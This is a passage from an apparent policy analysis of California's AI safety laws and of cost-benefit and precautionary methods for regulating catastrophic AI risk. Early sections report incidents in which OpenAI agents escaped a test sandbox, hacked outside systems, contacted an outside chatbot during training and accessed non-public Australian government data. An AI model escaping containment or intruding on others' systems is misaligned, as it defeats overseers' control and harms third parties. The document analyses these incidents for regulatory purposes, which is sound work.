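| **May 26**, when staff saw the models online | May 29, 41 days before the attack began | June 10, 29 days before |
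| **July 21**, when OpenAI announced its part | July 24 | August 5 |

Only California's law was in force. A report on August 5 would have come 15 days after OpenAI's own announcement and changed almost nothing. A report on June 10 could have mattered, but Cal OES would have had to recognise the danger from very little information, since Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. California's law also gives Cal OES no power to halt a test. OpenAI had far more information, and 44 days between noticing the escape and the start of the attack, but the attack still happened. The company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

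A June report may have been most likely to help through its effect inside OpenAI. A team that must tell the state about an escape has to explain it to the company's lawyers and senior managers first, and one of them might have stopped the test. This is plausible, but nobody has evidence of how often it would happen.

Incident reports can help prevent later attacks, but stopping one in progress requires automatic controls. No reporting deadline would have interrupted the attack. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours, and California's shortest deadline is 24 hours. In a later episode on September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training continue for another two hours before anyone intervened.

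OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government about that intrusion in September. The shortest possible gap, from June 30 to September 1, is 63 days, more than four times California's reporting deadline.

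But the state laws would probably not have required a report here either, because no one was injured. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the intrusion, so a company with poor monitoring can find one months late and still report it on time. And the report would have gone to an emergency agency in California, but the people who needed the warning were in Canberra. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful.

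### The first year of SB 53

There is still no public count of the reports developers have filed under SB 53. Cal OES will publish its first summary in 2027, and Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act. If no reports have been filed, companies may have had nothing to report, or they may have had many incidents that the act's definition excluded.

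California's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how much the reports left out. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. If those figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and many of these losses of control may have harmed no one. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has found the same problem and that it has published detailed reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

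California learned the larger figure through its attorney general's investigation. The lawsuit doesn't rest on SB 53 either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, both of which existed long before the act. In the unfair competition claim, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If that claim succeeds, it will show that companies were already liable for some false safety statements, so an assessor shouldn't credit SB 53 with creating that liability.

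Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, the most thorough review of the act so far, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and describe its main purpose as producing evidence for later policy, so preventing few disasters in its first year wouldn't count as failure. They also say California must do more to make sure companies report serious incidents and needs better ways to evaluate models. Some contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI, so the group knows the system well but is not entirely detached from it.

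Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* finds the act's whole approach too weak. It concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", because no one has to verify what companies write. The July attack partly supports this criticism. OpenAI's staff saw the models reach the internet in May but did not decide to stop, and an annual auditor would probably have missed the problem. Verification would have helped most if someone had tested the sandbox before OpenAI ran its hacking exercises in it.

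Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, which was vetoed, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. But a shutdown switch helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI could presumably have ended its own test at any time. The audits might have exposed the weak sandbox, depending on what the auditors chose to examine.

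People with opposite interests now think the reporting duties are too narrow. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for incidents in which they could break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, Governor Newsom's expert group recommended wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing and the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, stresses that none of this is law yet. An assessment of the existing acts should therefore leave out any protection these proposals might bring.

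### If developers already do most of this

The duty to publish a safety framework may prevent little harm, because the leading companies already published theirs. Supporters reply that the law keeps companies from dropping the practice later.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks, did not prevent the change.

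The act allows such changes. A company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The company has to keep the promises in its framework but may replace them with weaker ones. It may also make a pledge in a separate voluntary policy, which the act's penalties for breaking a framework wouldn't cover. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

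So the reply is right that a company must keep a framework, but mostly wrong about what the framework must contain. A company can't stop publishing one, and it can't quietly ignore one that is still in force. Both restrictions have some value. If a company secretly dropped a safeguard to win a race, an employee or a prosecutor could point to the written promise. But a company willing to explain itself in public can lower its standards whenever it likes, and Anthropic's announcement suggests that the embarrassment is bearable.

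An assessor can estimate the effect by multiplying three numbers. Suppose that good frameworks, where companies follow them, remove 10% of the risk. Without a law, there is a 30% chance that companies would abandon them, and the law has a 50% chance of preserving their substance if so. The law's own contribution is

$$10\% \times 30\% \times 50\% = 1.5\%$$

Someone who credited it with the full 10% would overstate its benefit almost sevenfold. After February, 50% may be generous.

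The baseline argument is weaker for companies that publish little, and weaker still for incident reports if companies really keep two-thirds of their incidents to themselves. Unfortunately, the state laws' heaviest requirements cover work the leading developers already do, and the laws exclude most of the incidents those developers have been slow to disclose.

### Reporting rules in other industries

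Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure rules in industries where the harm is easier to count. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the programme's first decade or so. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

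The whole fall can't be attributed to the law, because other pollution rules were tightening at the same time. Some of the reported fall may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the companies' figures with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements. Governments have no equivalent of an air monitor for AI, so they would have more trouble catching a developer whose reports were too optimistic.

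A study of drinking water has a better comparison group. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report any violations of safety standards to their customers every year, but only larger suppliers had to mail the report to each household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

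A 2010 mining law offers a test of the baseline argument. It required mine owners listed on American stock exchanges to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same information online. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* that violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners were not listed. A disclosure rule can evidently have an effect even when it reveals nothing new, perhaps because it leads investors and directors to read the information.

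Some favourable estimates have not held up. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that displaying hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had raised the number of cases before the grades appeared. Cases fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

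Aviation has the closest precedent for confidential incident reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was a response to this failure. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence, NASA's analysts alert the rest of the industry, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

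OpenAI's position in May 2026 resembled United's. It knew that its models could get out of a sandbox, and a quick warning might have led other laboratories to check theirs. But according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law provides for only a yearly summary to the governor and legislature. That is too slow to work as an alert. Arnold and Llerena recommend that governments be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies, and that companies be allowed to report anonymously so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

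Even in aviation, nobody knows how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. Flying became much safer over the decades the system has been running, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there is no comparable group of American pilots without a reporting system.

The state AI laws will probably achieve less than the measured effects of 10% to 50%. The water suppliers and mine owners had to report violations of standards that someone else had set. Customers or investors could see which company was responsible, and the companies generally knew how to fix the problem. Frontier developers write their own standards, the public will see incidents only in anonymised form, and researchers don't yet know how to make the most capable models reliably safe. The studies also measured frequent, moderate harms rather than rare, extreme ones.

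In the invented examples, frameworks and incident reports together remove about 2.5% of the baseline risk. As a main estimate, an assessor could reasonably assume that the current state laws remove 1% to 5%, and also show the results for zero and for 10%, which is roughly the effect in the mining study. These figures are judgements, and the assessor should revise the range once Cal OES publishes its first summary. A law that also covered escapes and intrusions in which nobody was hurt, and that let the authority warn other companies immediately, would justify a higher estimate.

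## How much risk reduction would justify the cost

An assessor who doesn't trust an effectiveness estimate of 1% to 5% enough to base a calculation on it can do a *break-even analysis* instead. The assessor calculates how large a rule's benefits would have to be to cover its costs, then judges whether benefits that large are plausible.

For a safety rule, the main result is the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest fall in the yearly probability of a catastrophe at which benefits equal costs:

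$$\text{break-even risk reduction} = \frac{C}{H}$$

Here *C* is the rule's yearly cost, direct and indirect, and *H* is again the value of the harm. If a rule costs $10 million a year and the catastrophe would do $1 billion of harm, the rule has to lower the yearly probability by 1 percentage point. Dividing by *e*, the effectiveness, gives the baseline risk that must exist for the rule to be worthwhile:

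$$\text{baseline risk required} = \frac{C}{H \times e}$$

A rule that removes a tenth of the risk, for example, lowers it by 1 percentage point only if the risk was 10% to begin with.

### An illustrative law

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year complying with a law. The total, $50 million a year, is about three times the earlier rough estimate for the state laws. Suppose also that the law removes 1% of the risk and that each death counts as a loss of $10 million. The last two columns add $5 billion a year in indirect costs, about what a 33-week delay to one leading developer's model would cost in the earlier example.

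| Harm from one catastrophe | Break-even reduction, $50 million | Baseline risk required | Break-even reduction, $5.05 billion | Baseline risk required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion loss** | 5 points a year | Five events a year | Five events a year | 505 events a year |
| **10,000 deaths ($100 billion)** | 0.05 points | 5% a year | 5 points | Five events a year |
| **1 million deaths ($10 trillion)** | 0.0005 points | 0.05% a year | 0.05 points | 5% a year |

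If the worst that AI can do is cause a $1 billion accident, this law isn't worth its cost even before counting indirect costs, because it would break even only if there were five such accidents a year without it. If AI could kill a million people, the law would pay for itself if one such disaster would otherwise happen every 2,000 years. Including indirect costs multiplies these break-even rates by 101, so a million-death disaster would have to happen about every 20 years without the law to justify it.

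Compliance spending has much less influence. If each developer spent $10 million instead of $5 million, the total cost with indirect losses would rise 1%, from $5.05 billion to $5.1 billion. Without indirect losses, the extra spending would double every threshold, but that is small compared with the range of harm in the table, where the last row is 10,000 times the first. If regulation reduced the risk by 5% instead of 1%, the baseline risk needed to justify the cost would fall to a fifth.

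### How agencies have used it

Circular A-4 tells agencies to calculate a break-even point when a rule has important effects that they can't express in money. The fullest defence of the practice comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA, the White House review office, from 2009 to 2012. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, collects official examples, including these:

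| Rule or proposal | Cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity card readers at ports** | $26.5 million a year | One average terrorist attack prevented every 130.9 years |
| **Controls on sales of ammonium nitrate** | $95.5 million a year | One attack like the Oklahoma City bombing prevented every 14.1 years |
| **Standards against sexual abuse in prisons** | $468.5 million a year | 1,671 fewer victims a year, under 1% of the total |
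| **Reports on railway crossings** | $1.52 million over 20 years | 0.015% fewer crossing accidents |
| **Safer loading of tanker trucks** | $3.5 million a year | 40% fewer incidents at the affected firms |

The Coast Guard valued an average attack on a port at about $3.47 billion, so the card readers had to lower the yearly probability of an attack by 0.76 percentage points to justify their cost. It also wrote that the readers would be worthwhile if they lowered the likelihood of an attack "by more than 1 percent each year", which is true only if it meant a percentage point. If the baseline probability is 10% a year, a 1% reduction lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $3.5 million, or about an eighth of the cost. Someone assessing an AI law could easily confuse percentages with percentage points in the same way.

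The Department of Homeland Security based its ammonium nitrate figure on the Oklahoma City bombing. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, added the cost of the building and other losses, and got $1.35 billion. Controls that stopped half of such attacks would therefore break even only if one would otherwise happen every seven years. Nobody in the United States carried out another attack on that scale with the chemical in the 16 years between the bombing and the department's proposal. The proposal looks doubtful on that record, although a future attack could have been much worse.

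The railway reports are the closest of these examples to a duty to report AI incidents, since railways only had to supply information, which would reduce accidents only if somebody used it. The break-even point was tiny because the reports were cheap and crossing accidents are common. But officials could count the accidents, so they only had to judge how effective the reports would be. The Justice Department also had an estimate of how many prisoners were abused, yet Sunstein still thinks it should have explained why it expected the standards to prevent at least 1,671 cases. For frontier AI, an assessor has to judge both the baseline risk and how much a rule would reduce it.

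### Financial rules and the courts

A financial crisis is in some ways a better comparison, because it is rare and very costly, and nobody knows how much a single rule does to prevent one. Sunstein considers a rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and a crisis that costs between $150 billion and $51 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to lower the chance of a crisis by between 0.0006 and 3.3 percentage points, depending on which costs are used. The high end of that range is more than 5,000 times the low end.

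Sunstein's arithmetic is muddled. He suggests that a $5 billion rule would be justified if it lowered the risk of even the least costly crisis by 1%. But a reduction of one percentage point would be worth only $1.5 billion. To break even, the rule would have to lower the risk by 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percentage points. He admits that this seems high for a single rule, and that break-even analysis may not be realistic in some cases, in which case regulators might simply have to pick an option.

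Financial regulators have a legal reason to attempt the calculation anyway. Sunstein observes that courts seem to demand that they quantify a good deal, and he cites the 2011 ruling against the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on shareholder nominations.

An environmental case shows the danger of not putting a dollar value on benefits. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) describes how the Supreme Court struck down a rule on mercury from power plants in 2015. The EPA had put the rule's cost at $9.6 billion and the benefits of reducing mercury at about $5 million. It had described many other harms from mercury at length but given them no dollar value. It had also estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, mostly from reduced soot and other fine particles.

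Formally, the EPA lost because it had not considered cost before deciding to regulate. But Masur and Posner believe the ratio of costs to mercury benefits influenced the justices, and they call the decision not to put a dollar value on the other harms "fatal to the regulation". They also mention a 2008 case in which an appeals court ruled against an agency's rule because the agency had put no value on lower greenhouse gas emissions, though they say such rulings are rare.

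There seems to be no leading case in which a court upheld a rule because its break-even point was plausible. Courts have let agencies leave some benefits unquantified, so a break-even analysis would probably help an agency defend a rule if the agency also explained why the required risk reduction was realistic. An agency that published only the threshold would face a greater risk of a court striking down the rule.

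### The charge that the calculation is idle

Masur and Posner, who teach law at the University of Chicago, are the method's main critics. They examined all 106 major federal rules from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. For 56 of the rules, the agency gave no figure for the costs, the benefits or both. The problem continued in fiscal year 2023. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a White House report on 30 major rules from that year, of which 36.7% "did not quantify either costs or benefits".

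Masur and Posner object that a break-even point doesn't tell an agency what to do. An official who calls a reduction of 0.05 percentage points plausible must have some idea of how large the reduction will be. Masur and Posner want the official to publish that estimate, state how confident they are in it, and revise it as evidence comes in. Once the agency has done this, they consider calculating the break-even point "idle".

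They illustrate this with a chemical that might harm factory workers. Masks would cost $1 million. An experienced official guesses that 100 workers will breathe the chemical, that each has a 1% chance of dying from it, and that half will get ten headaches a year and would pay $20 to avoid each one. If a life is valued at $6 million, the masks are worth $6.01 million. Every number is a guess, but a critic can dispute each one separately, and the agency can later check how many workers had headaches.

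The break-even point is still useful because it shows how much confidence the decision needs, which the estimated benefit alone does not. In this example, almost all of the benefit comes from the 1% chance of death. The masks would break even at a chance of about 0.17%, so the official could have overestimated the chance sixfold and the rule would still pass. If the masks cost $5.9 million instead, a small error would reverse the result, even though the estimated benefit would still be $6.01 million.

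Masur and Posner are right, though, that a break-even point can hide a guess. If the illustrative law needs to reduce risk by 0.05 percentage points, a supporter can call that "surely achievable" without saying whether the baseline risk is 5% and the law removes a hundredth of it, or the risk is 0.1% and the law removes half. An opponent might accept the supporter's estimate of the baseline risk but reject the estimate of how much of it the law would remove. Publishing both estimates would show where they disagree.

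Revising the numbers later would be harder for AI than for headaches. Five more years without a catastrophe would barely change an estimate that the yearly risk is 0.05%. But the authorities could learn how many incidents developers reported and how often anyone acted on a report, which would improve the estimate of effectiveness. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, points out that extra analysis takes staff time and can delay valuable rules. That is a good reason not to commission a two-year study of a $50 million law, but the authorities could still write down their assumptions in an afternoon.

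### When any rule can pass

The calculation is least useful when the imagined harm is enormous. If extinction is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, as before, the $50 million law would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 68 million. Few people could confidently deny that it would. But they couldn't confidently deny that a law requiring developers to hold weekly safety meetings would break even either, and that doesn't make the two laws equally good.

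A change that small could also be for the worse without anyone noticing. If compliance took a few engineers away from testing models, the law might raise the chance of extinction by one in 68 million. The threshold doesn't help an assessor who can't tell whether the law raises or lowers the risk, so supporters need evidence that the duties work before they use a figure for extinction. How much weight to give tiny probabilities of unlimited harm is a separate question.

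Small units can make a weak case look strong in other ways too. The Justice Department found that one requirement in a rule on wheelchair access to toilets would break even if each use was worth $2.20 to the user. Sunstein warns that such figures mislead, because at $2 a visit, someone who goes twice a day on 300 working days would need to value the change at $1,200 a year. Similarly, an indirect cost of $5 billion looks small when stated as about $15 per American.

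### Upper and lower bounds

Sunstein answers some of these objections by looking for a *floor* or a *ceiling* on the benefits. An agency that doesn't know how much a rule will achieve may still know the minimum or maximum. The rule passes if the floor is above the cost and fails if the ceiling is below it.

For an AI law, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts can provide rough limits. The table solves the formula for the share of each risk that the illustrative law would have to remove to justify its cost, counting only American deaths. The smaller events kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the last row covers a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

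| Assumed harm | Probability per year | Expected loss per year | Share to remove, $50 million | Share to remove, $5.05 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each smaller event kills 50 people** | 3.9% | $20 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| **Each smaller event does $100 billion of damage** | 3.9% | $3.9 billion | 1.3% | Impossible |
| **A tenth of Americans die** | 0.07% | $240 billion | 0.02% | 2.1% |

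If every event were as small as in the first row, the law couldn't recover even its compliance cost if it prevented them all. In the second row, it would need to be 1.3% effective to break even, which is near the bottom of the 1% to 5% range suggested for the state laws. With $5 billion of indirect cost, it couldn't break even in that row even if it worked perfectly. Only the risk of mass death could then justify it, so someone who accepts the $5 billion figure but thinks mass death practically impossible should oppose the law. These limits are approximate, since some of the smaller events could do more than $100 billion of damage, but they show which disagreements matter to the decision.

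Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that officials can set such limits reliably. If they know too little to give a best estimate, he sees no strong reason to trust their highest and lowest estimates. Groups that work together tend to ignore dissent, and years without an accident make people complacent. Agencies failed to foresee that terrorists would fly jets into buildings or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. A highest estimate based on what officials can imagine would probably be too low for AI as well.

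He also warns against asking only whether the benefits will *probably* exceed the break-even point. Suppose a law costs $50 million a year, with a 90% chance of preventing $10 million of expected harm a year and a 10% chance of preventing $1 billion. Its benefits will probably fall short of its cost, but they average $109 million a year, so the law is worth having. An assessor should therefore compare the cost with the average benefit, including the unlikely cases.

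### Comparison with similar rules

When an agency has no lower or upper bound for a benefit, Sunstein suggests borrowing one from other assessments. The value of a statistical life can serve as the ceiling for an injury, since few injuries are worse than death. At $10 million per life, preventing 51 serious injuries, enough to meet SB 53's casualty threshold, would be worth at most $510 million. If the injuries were about as bad as a non-fatal heart attack, which the EPA valued at $100,000 to $200,000, preventing them would be worth only about $5 million to $10 million. A law costing $50 million a year would then have to prevent at least five such incidents a year to justify its cost.

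Borrowed values still need checking. Sunstein applies his approach to a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars, whose costs exceeded its quantified benefits by about $200 million. He suggests that easier parking might be worth $30 per car and multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million, which would nearly close the gap. The correct product is $1.8 million, a hundredth of his figure. Readers can catch the mistake only because he wrote out his inputs instead of simply saying that the unquantified benefits were large enough.

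An assessor can also compare the cost of an AI law with the cost of similar rules already in force. A Coast Guard rule that took effect on July 16, 2025 requires ports and shipping companies to write cybersecurity plans and report incidents, according to the legal blog Byte Back. GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* puts its cost at about $139 million a year and notes that the Coast Guard said it could not quantify the benefits. If a serious cyberattack on American shipping cost $5 billion (an invented figure), the rule would have to prevent one every 36 years to break even.

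A wider federal proposal from 2024 would require companies in many industries to report cyber incidents. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* puts the total cost at about $1.4 billion for 316,000 organisations by 2033, or roughly $4,400 each. The illustrative AI law costs each developer far more, but its ten-year total of $500 million is much lower because it covers only ten companies.

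A legislator who thinks $139 million a year is reasonable for cybersecurity plans at ports can't consistently dismiss a $50 million AI law just because nobody has quantified its benefits. But the port rule could be a mistake, and officials have records of real cyberattacks to guide them when they regulate port security. The comparison also ignores indirect costs, which could be far larger for AI.

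If neither bounds nor comparisons are available, the agency can still state the conditions that would make its rule worthwhile, which Sunstein calls a *conditional justification*. For the illustrative law with no indirect cost, the justification might read: "This law is worth having if AI would otherwise cause a disaster with 10,000 deaths at least once every 20 years, and the law prevents at least one in a hundred such disasters." Readers can disagree with either condition, and later evidence may show that one of them is false. Someone still has to decide whether the conditions hold, and Sunstein accepts in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis is "difficult or perhaps impossible" when officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

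## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A legislator who reads a conditional justification still has to decide whether AI would otherwise kill 10,000 people every 20 years, and informed people can't agree on that. This is called *deep uncertainty*. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from ordinary risk, where the probabilities are known. Several rules exist for making decisions under deep uncertainty, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes.

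Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability, from bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range. AI looks like a bounded case with a very wide range. In the forecasting exercise described earlier, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

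An old shortcut is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the outcomes are divided. With two possible outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Splitting "no catastrophe" into "slow progress" and "fast progress" lowers that chance to 33% without any new evidence.

### Acting on a best guess

The most direct approach is to guess the probability anyway, multiply it by the harm and compare the result with the cost of regulation. The judge Richard Posner argued for cost-benefit analysis of extreme risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also takes this approach, using mainly one philosopher's personal estimates as inputs.

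The approach assumes that a probability is a degree of belief, so a person can always give one, even for an event that has never happened. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The approach also assumes that a society should choose the option with the best average result.

Sunstein disputes the first premise. He has two Labradors whose reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, and nobody would base a policy on those. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which someone could press a political scientist to estimate the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be odd to act on the answer.

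The best reply is that the legislature has to vote, and its vote will imply a probability whether or not anyone writes one down. If the guess is written down, people can at least criticise it. The guess may not need to be accurate either. Gilson quotes Charles Jones as saying that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to do something.

How much the accuracy of a risk estimate matters depends on what the law costs. Suppose that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, that the risk is constant for 75 years, and that the $50 million law from the last section removes 1% of it. Counting American lives only, the law is worth about $540 million a year on the sceptical forecasters' estimate and $100 billion on the concerned forecasters', so its benefits exceed its costs on both. If the law also causes $5 billion a year in indirect costs, its benefits exceed its costs only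 on the concerned group's estimate. The two groups could therefore agree on a cheap law while disagreeing about the danger, provided they both believe it would remove 1% of the risk.

### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is meant for cases where scientists can't determine how large a danger is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reviews its history in international law, where versions of the principle vary in strength.

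The weak form of the precautionary principle, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It assumes little more than that proof may come too late. Critics usually complain, correctly, that it gives a government almost no guidance on how much to do, but it does rule out one common argument. During the debate on SB 1047, the trade group Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as having "no basis in reality". Under the weak form, a lack of proof would not be enough to reject the bill.

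The newsletter AI Snake Oil (later renamed AI as Normal Technology) argued that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws, since governments already regulate climate change and pandemics based on estimates.

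The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something potentially dangerous. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) declares that where potential harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Applied to AI, this would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe. The strong form also assumes that allowing a dangerous activity is a much worse mistake than blocking a safe one.

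Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each might cause harm that nobody fully understands. Supporters can reply that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it, as a judge of the International Court of Justice pointed out about French nuclear tests. This is a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to make them prove a model safe, which may be impossible for anyone.

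### Maximin

Under *maximin*, an official picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances of each outcome, B looks sensible.

Maximin looks sensible here because the example meets three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out. The chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about the extra gains the riskier option might bring, and could hardly accept its worst outcome. Gardiner adds that the worst outcome must be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters don't decide the choice.

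Sunstein thinks economists are wrong to object that only someone with infinite fear of risk would follow the rule. They argue that it makes no sense to refuse an option with a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of the remaining 0.0001%, but this supplies the probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. He takes more seriously the objections that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that Rawls's second condition seldom holds. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

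He gives an example in which the rule goes badly wrong. Allowing a new technology would lead to anything from a $10 million loss to a $2 billion gain each year, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require a ban to avoid the $10 million loss. A society following the rule could also spend everything on preventing the first of many uncertain catastrophes, leaving nothing to address a terrible but not catastrophic event with a 90% chance of happening.

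Before using the rule, Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what a society gives up by avoiding it. Both questions may have rough answers even when the probabilities can't be estimated. His 2020 article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation, but attractive in some conditions, including when probabilities are unknown or very bad outcomes are unusually likely.

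Tokson considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, and supported SB 1047 as a small step. But a law that makes a catastrophe less likely doesn't change the worst case. An official who applied maximin literally would reject a reporting duty, because the worst outcome with the duty is the same disaster plus the compliance costs. Tokson seems to mean something looser, that officials should reduce a serious risk of catastrophe without waiting for exact numbers. That is reasonable, but it is closer to weak precaution than to maximin.

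### Fixed limits on risk

Some industries have an upper limit on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators can take cost into account only once the risk is below the upper limit. Between the two figures, they have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

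A fixed limit on risk assumes that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and that someone can measure the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. The second assumption is the obvious problem for AI. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones.

Their solution is to use the limit indirectly. A regulator or company sets it, works out which model capabilities would probably push the risk over it, and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. Testers then only have to measure capabilities. Someone still has to guess the risk, but they do it earlier, when nobody is waiting to release a product. Koessler and colleagues also want limits to inform decisions without settling them.

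A limit borrowed from another industry could be very demanding. The safety-case proposal by Buhl and colleagues used a limit of a one in ten million chance per year for an event that kills 1,000 people. The median expert forecast for AI killing a tenth of humanity is equivalent to about 0.07% a year, which is 7,000 times that limit, and for a far worse event. The forecast covers all AI while the limit covers a single system, but this explains little of the gap.

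### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis breaks down entirely in some cases. He based this argument on his *dismal theorem*, which he applied to climate change.

One is a strong aversion to ruin. In Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. When γ is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption does roughly ten times as much harm as the one before, so the total harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

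The other is a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Weitzman expects one because, even if outcomes really follow an ordinary bell curve, an analyst with little data doesn't know how wide the curve is and has to allow for it being much wider than it looks.

The table puts the two together, with invented probabilities. One unit of harm is the harm from losing half of all consumption.

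| Consumption left | Harm | Thin tail: chance | Chance × harm | Fat tail: chance | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A tenth** | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
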